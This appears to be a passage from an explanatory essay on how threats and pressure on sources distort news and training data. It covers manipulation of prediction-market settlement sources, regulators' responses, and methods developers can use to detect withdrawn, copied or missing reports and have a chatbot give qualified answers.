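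If a bettor has $900,000 at stake and a single source has a 1% chance of giving in, that chance is worth $9,000 to the bettor. If the exchange instead requires two of three such sources to agree, and they decide independently, the chance of changing the result falls to about 0.03%, worth about $270. If two of the sources copy the third, the chance goes back to 1%. There may not be three sources for a small explosion in a forest, in which case the exchange could refuse to offer the bet.

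It would also help if exchanges waited before paying out. The Institute for the Study of War removed the false Russian advance from its map within hours, so an exchange that waited two days and used the corrected map would have settled that bet correctly. The exchange could tell from the institute's new notices which version was final. But a delay gives bettors more time to threaten somebody, and in Fabian's case they kept adding money while the result was in dispute, so the exchange should stop taking bets once the event has happened.

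Exchanges could limit how much a person can win on a bet that depends on one source. Limiting the stake would not be enough, since the trader who won over $21,000 on the Paris temperature had bet only $119. Traders could get around a limit by using several accounts, so exchanges would have to check identities.

American regulators have taken some steps in this direction. In March 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission told exchanges to identify the data sources that would settle a contract and assess how well those sources could resist manipulation, according to the trade site InGame. Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) interprets the same advice as telling exchanges to avoid contracts whose outcome one person can easily manipulate. Tupikova's *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (2026) reports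 that in September the staff said they would presume that bets on whether someone will say a particular word or attend an event are open to manipulation.

Most of this advice concerns people who can change the event itself. Fabian could change only his report of where a missile landed, so the advice about assessing sources would do the most to protect someone in his position. Nobody seems to have measured whether threats to reporters fall when exchanges follow this advice.

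### What developers can check

Some pressure will succeed anyway. Developers have several ways to look for its effects, each with its own blind spot.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dated copies of pages | A story that a newspaper withdrew or softened later | A story that it never ran |
| Trace where text came from | Many reports with one origin | Copies that someone has thoroughly reworded |
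| Compare answers across languages | A slant that is stronger in one language | An omission in every language |
| Compare news with independent records | Events that newspapers left out | Events that someone also kept out of the records |

Xie and colleagues used dated copies to discover the changes in medical grant summaries, but they needed separate trial records to find out whether the research had changed too.

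A developer can't trace a text's origin by its web address alone, because most of the pages that matched Chinese state media were not on known government or news sites. Waight and colleagues found those pages by looking for shared wording, and a developer can group copies the same way. Suppose four pages say that the mill accident injured four workers and one correctly says eleven. If the four all copied the mill's press release, they count as one source, and the false figure's share of the evidence falls from 80% to 50%. The developer still has to find out which figure is right, for example by checking whether either writer spoke to the hospital.

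The developer should keep all the copies, record which pages belong together, and count each group once when weighing evidence. Models learn a fact better when it appears more often, and a copy may be all that survives after a newspaper withdraws its story.

Asking the same question in several languages is an easy way to find possible problems, as the audit of 37 countries showed, but it does not establish which answer is right.

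Independent records can show that something is missing from the news, as coroners' files did in Mexico. A death register can reveal an unusual number of deaths in a town whose newspapers reported nothing. Satellites can detect a large fire or a destroyed village, but not eleven injured workers inside a factory.

Two incomplete lists can even give an estimate of how many events are missing from both. If newspapers report A events, another record contains B, and M events appear in both, the estimated total is

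N = A × B / M

Suppose newspapers reported 48 factory accidents, an insurer recorded 50, and 24 appear on both lists. The newspapers covered 24 of the insurer's 50 accidents, or 48%. If they also covered 48% of all accidents, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 74, so about 26 are on neither. But this assumes the lists miss accidents for unrelated reasons. If factory owners hide the same accidents from reporters and the insurer, the lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimated total will be too low.

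Developers can also train models to say when the record is thin or contested. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank encourages guessing. If a wrong answer costs k points, a model does better by answering only when its chance of being right is above

k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of three points, that is 75%. This works if the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, but a model trained on many pages containing "four" may be very confident and wrong. The model also needs the results of the checks on its sources.

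Researchers have tested some of these methods separately, mostly for other purposes. In a fuller trial, they could remove stories from a news archive, some at random and others as if to please an advertiser. They could then count how many removals of the second kind the methods detected and how many false alarms the methods raised.

### From a missing story to a qualified answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether anyone was hurt in an accident at a paper mill in March. The chatbot searches and finds no news reports, only three business websites and the mill's press release about "a brief interruption to production."

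1. The three websites have copied the press release. The chatbot therefore has one source, which has an interest in the answer.
2. Dated copies of the regional newspaper's site contain no story about the mill. There is no sign that the newspaper withdrew one.
3. In earlier years, a register of workplace injuries listed 25 accidents at mills, and the newspaper reported 12 of them, or 48%. It reported 80% of accidents at other factories. If a mill has a 30% chance of an accident each month, the chance that a silent month had one is about 18%, not the 8% that would follow from the newspaper's usual coverage. With only 25 accidents to go on, the chance could reasonably be anywhere from 12% to 23%.
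4. This year's register is not out yet, but the hospital's daily figures show eleven admissions for chemical burns on one day in March. It normally has about one a month. Suppose a jump like that occurs in 20% of months with a mill accident and 1% of months without one. The chance of an accident then rises from 18% to about 82%.

The last figure depends heavily on how often the hospital has such days for other reasons. If such days occurred in 5% of months without an accident, instead of 1%, the chance of an accident would be only 47%. The chatbot should therefore avoid a flat yes or no. It could say that it found no news report of injuries, that the mill mentioned only an interruption, and that the hospital admitted eleven people with chemical burns on one day that month. It could add that an accident at the mill may explain the admissions but nobody has confirmed it. It should not accuse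 the mill of suppressing the story, because the newspaper may have missed it for another reason.

### How these methods can go wrong

Weighting text by who controls each outlet would be fairer than giving less weight to all text from countries with little press freedom. State media supplied only 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in one large training corpus, so a penalty on everything in Belarusian would fall mainly on the other 92%, including the work of dissidents and exiled reporters. It would not reduce the state's share of Belarusian text, because every page would lose the same proportion of its weight. It would only make foreign accounts count for more, and their writers may know less about what happened. Who controls an outlet is still an imperfect guide to accuracy, since a state broadcaster can report an earthquake accurately and an exile can be wrong about one.

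Old copies can preserve honest mistakes. A system that treated every revision as tampering would restore the first official estimate of US job growth in June 2025, which was far too high. Developers should store any explanation for a change beside the old version, and treat an unexplained deletion as a reason to look for more evidence. Some deletions protect people, such as when a newspaper removes a reporter's name after a threat. An archive that anyone can search may still reveal the name, so developers may need to hide such details or restrict access.

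People can also exploit a system that gives cautious answers on contested subjects. A company that cannot get a true report withdrawn could pay for articles disputing it, to make it look contested. The rewritten US government page on vaccines and autism could also lead a model to describe a well-supported conclusion as uncertain. To resist this, the developer would have to weigh the independent evidence on each side rather than just count objections.

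The hardest problem is who decides which sources were under pressure. A developer could give less weight to newspapers that criticise it, or a government could insist that outlets with foreign donors are unreliable. Developers could limit this power by publishing their criteria, judging individual claims instead of whole outlets, and letting outside researchers inspect the material they gave less weight. But detailed rules would also help people evade them. If a developer announced that it trusted any figure confirmed by two newspapers and a hospital, the mill's owner would know which institutions to pressure.
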